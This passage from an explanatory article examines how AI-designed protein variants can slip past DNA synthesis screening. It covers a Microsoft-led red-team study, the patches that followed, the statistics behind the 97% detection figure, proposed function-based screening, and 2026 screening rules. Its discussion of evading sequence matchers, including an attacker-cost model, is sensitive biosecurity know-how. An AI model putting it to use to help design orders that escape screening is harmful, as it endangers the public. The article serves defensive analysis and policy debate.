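Microsoft scientists tested this weakness with DNA manufacturers, developers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that works on screening standards. The manufacturers included Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

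The researchers used openly available AI design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening tools. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins in a laboratory.

Thousands of variants got past the screening tools. Some tools already detected the variants reliably, but others did not. The developers then wrote and installed patches. Afterward, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier report on the same project by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

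An average over four tools can hide a weak one. Three tools that each caught 99% and a fourth that caught 91% would also average 97%, but a customer could choose a company that uses the fourth. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, standardized its members' screening partly to stop buyers from shopping around for a lax supplier.

### What the 97% is a percentage of

Nobody knows how many of the variants would work, so the researchers estimated it. Software predicted each variant's shape and gave the prediction a confidence score. The researchers counted a variant as more likely to work if its predicted shape closely matched the original protein's and the confidence score was high.

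Leaving out the other variants is reasonable, because a matcher that misses a useless protein has done no harm. But it makes the detection rate depend on how good the estimate is. Suppose the design software produces 10,000 variants, of which 2,000 are judged likely to work. The matcher catches 97% of those and half of the other 8,000. Its detection rate over all the variants is

(1,940 + 4,000) / 10,000 = 59%.

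If the estimate is perfect, the 59% is irrelevant. But suppose that only half of the 2,000 really work, and that 2% of the other 8,000 do too, for a total of 1,160 working variants. If the matcher catches working and useless variants at the same rate within each group, it would catch 970 of the 1,000 working variants in the first group and 80 of the 160 in the second, or about 91% overall. That rate is still high, but the share of working variants that escape would be about three times the 3% implied by the headline figure.

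A protein with the right predicted shape can also fail for reasons that a shape comparison does not measure. Function often depends on exact details at a few positions in the chain, and a cell may not make useful amounts of the protein. The group judged most likely to work may therefore contain many variants that don't.

### Repair before publication

According to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft had an internal report on the problem by October 27, 2023. The *Science* paper came out almost two years later. In the meantime, the researchers kept the problem confidential while they worked with the companies on patches, which is how software companies often handle security flaws.

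Even after publication, the researchers shared the sensitive data only through tiered access. IBBIS handles requests, and what people can obtain depends on who they are and how dangerous the material could be. The drawback is that most outsiders cannot check the 97% figure, much as they cannot check the error rates quoted for PhotoDNA.

Coordinated repair is easier for DNA screening than for image hashes, because a screener that holds the cataloged sequences can change its comparison method without rebuilding the catalog. The DNA screening patches were also in use before most people heard of the weakness, whereas some of Deryck and colleagues' attacks still affected the deployed version of PhotoDNA.

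### Outside experts and later tests

Three scientists commented on the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk serious but said that producing enough of a working toxin from an AI-generated sequence takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The study did not test whether the variants could be made, and many might be impossible or too difficult to make. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought people should be aware of the finding but not alarmed by it. Francesco Aprile of Imperial College London described the patches as a practical and timely safeguard.

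Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since addressed part of Krasnogor's objection in a laboratory study. They redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, made them and tested whether they still worked. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that the design tools used in the study may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to escape a patched matcher.

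This is better evidence than a predicted shape, and the researchers obtained it without making anything dangerous. However, a harmless protein may tolerate redesign better or worse than a harmful one, and the result applies only to the design tools tested. The study also shares an author with the original project, so it is not fully independent.

In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues reported a harder test of the four patched tools. Two did well without further changes. The third missed too many redesigned sequences, and the fourth flagged too many redesigned harmless proteins, included as a control. Newer versions of those two tools did better. The researchers concluded that even a determined attacker would probably have an order flagged.

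Their test set weakens that conclusion somewhat, because it contained only variants that at least three of the four tools had caught in the original study. The results therefore could not show how the tools would perform on variants that most of them had missed. They did show that the patches worked under conditions they had not been tuned for.

The two groups' 2026 papers, which share several authors, make compatible claims, though they can seem to disagree about how urgent the problem is. Abel and colleagues write that AI tools can already generate working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. Wittmann and colleagues write that current tools seem largely unable to produce the extreme differences that would defeat patched screening. A protein can differ substantially from every natural protein and still resemble one closely enough for screening to match it. Both groups expect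 this margin of safety to shrink as design tools improve.

### Screening by what a protein does

A matcher could detect more harmful proteins if it compared what proteins do instead of their sequences. Two proteins with little sequence in common may fold into the same shape or bind to the same target, and a matcher that predicts those properties could still link them. Such a matcher would resemble an embedding filter for text.

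Some screeners already take the simpler approach of adding variants to the catalog, but nobody could list them all. A short protein of 75 amino acids has 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one sequence in 10¹¹ can perform even a simple binding function. If the true share were close to that limit, about 4 × 10⁸⁶ sequences would still work.

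They argue that the rarity of working proteins also makes prediction possible. To work, a protein has to fold stably and hold certain parts in the right places. These requirements leave patterns that an AI model can learn, including in sequences that never occurred in nature.

A screener can check whether one particular harmful function can be confidently ruled out, without working out everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose small models that each specialize in one function or a few, starting with functions that scientists already understand well. Each model would classify a sequence as cleared, probably having the function, or uncertain. An expert would review the order in the last two cases.

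False alarms increase with the number of models, just as they do with the size of a catalog. If 50 models each wrongly flag one harmless order in 1,000, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 4.9% of harmless orders. A company with 10,000 harmless orders a day would have about 490 to review. At half an hour each, experts would spend 245 hours a day on these reviews, and customers would wait longer for their DNA. Abel and colleagues suggest combining predictions of several properties into one profile of a protein, partly because a large collection of separate models may scale badly.

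Searching a database for similar sequences is fast, but predicting a protein's shape means running a large neural network, which adds to the cost of screening. If one prediction took a minute, 10,000 orders would take almost seven days of processor time. A company could spread the work over many machines, or use small specialized models first and predict the shapes of only the doubtful sequences. The second approach saves money, but if the small models wrongly clear an order, its shape is never checked.

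Training these models also requires examples of harmful proteins, including altered ones that still work, and a collection of these would be dangerous if it leaked. Abel and colleagues therefore want secure institutions to hold the data, trusted companies to receive only the trained models, and everyone else to submit sequences to an online service. Researchers also have little data on proteins unlike those found in nature, so they can't say with much confidence where the predictions fail.

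Some screening tools already use elements of function prediction. But as of July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues knew of no system ready for use that could identify harmful proteins mainly by their predicted function. Sequence matching will remain useful even after such a system exists, because it is inexpensive to run and reliable for known sequences and close variants.

Another approach is to watermark AI-generated proteins. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept, SynthID Bio, that does this without degrading the proteins' function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. A DNA company could use the watermark to learn where a design came from, even if the design matched nothing in the catalog. A missing watermark would prove little, because people can use design software that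 doesn't add one.

### Screening rules in late 2026

No American, British or EU-wide law yet requires every DNA company to screen its orders.

| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers | Loss of funding, with up to five years of ineligibility |
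| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposed regulation, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |

The United States has tied research funding to screening since its 2024 framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under the new policy the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screeners, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

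NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners by trying to get past them. Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will be barred from running any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. These details come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI welcomes the policy but objects that it does not cover privately funded buyers. A supplier that sells only to those buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

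Independent testing is an improvement because a supplier's promise to screen doesn't show what its matcher can detect. NTI wants Congress to extend verified screening to the whole market and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Bills in both chambers could be the basis for such a law. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

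American rules also affect foreign suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States buys about 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide. They add that major Chinese manufacturers belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its screening standards, although China has no national rules of its own.

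According to the European Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the EU, divergent or missing national rules weaken prevention. The proposal would cover private buyers, unlike the American policy. Health ministers first debated it on June 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that IBBIS offers a free open-source screener. Small companies could therefore screen orders in the meantime without paying for software, though they would still have to pay experts to review the flagged ones.

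### A variant that still has to work

Someone who alters an image to evade a matcher can see at once whether it is still recognizable. With a redesigned protein, software can predict whether it will work, but finding out requires making the protein and testing it in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and often unsuccessful.

The need for a working variant multiplies the effect of screening. Let d be the chance that the matcher flags a variant and w the chance that the variant works. If the two are independent, the average number of variants needed to get one working protein past the matcher is

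1 / (w(1 − d)).

For an edited picture that always stays recognizable, w is 1, so an attacker would need about 33 tries to get past a matcher that catches 97% of attempts. If only one protein variant in 100 works, the number rises to about 3,300, of which the matcher would flag more than 3,200. Variants that share a feature the matcher overlooks may all get through, so misses are not independent and the true number could be much lower. But each flagged order can lead a company to investigate the customer, and an attacker who receives an unflagged order still has to find out whether the protein works.

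Better design software would weaken this protection by raising the share of variants that work, and automated laboratories could make testing cheaper. Patches to the matcher change only d. The cost of failed attempts depends on how hard it is to make a working protein, and screening companies don't control that.
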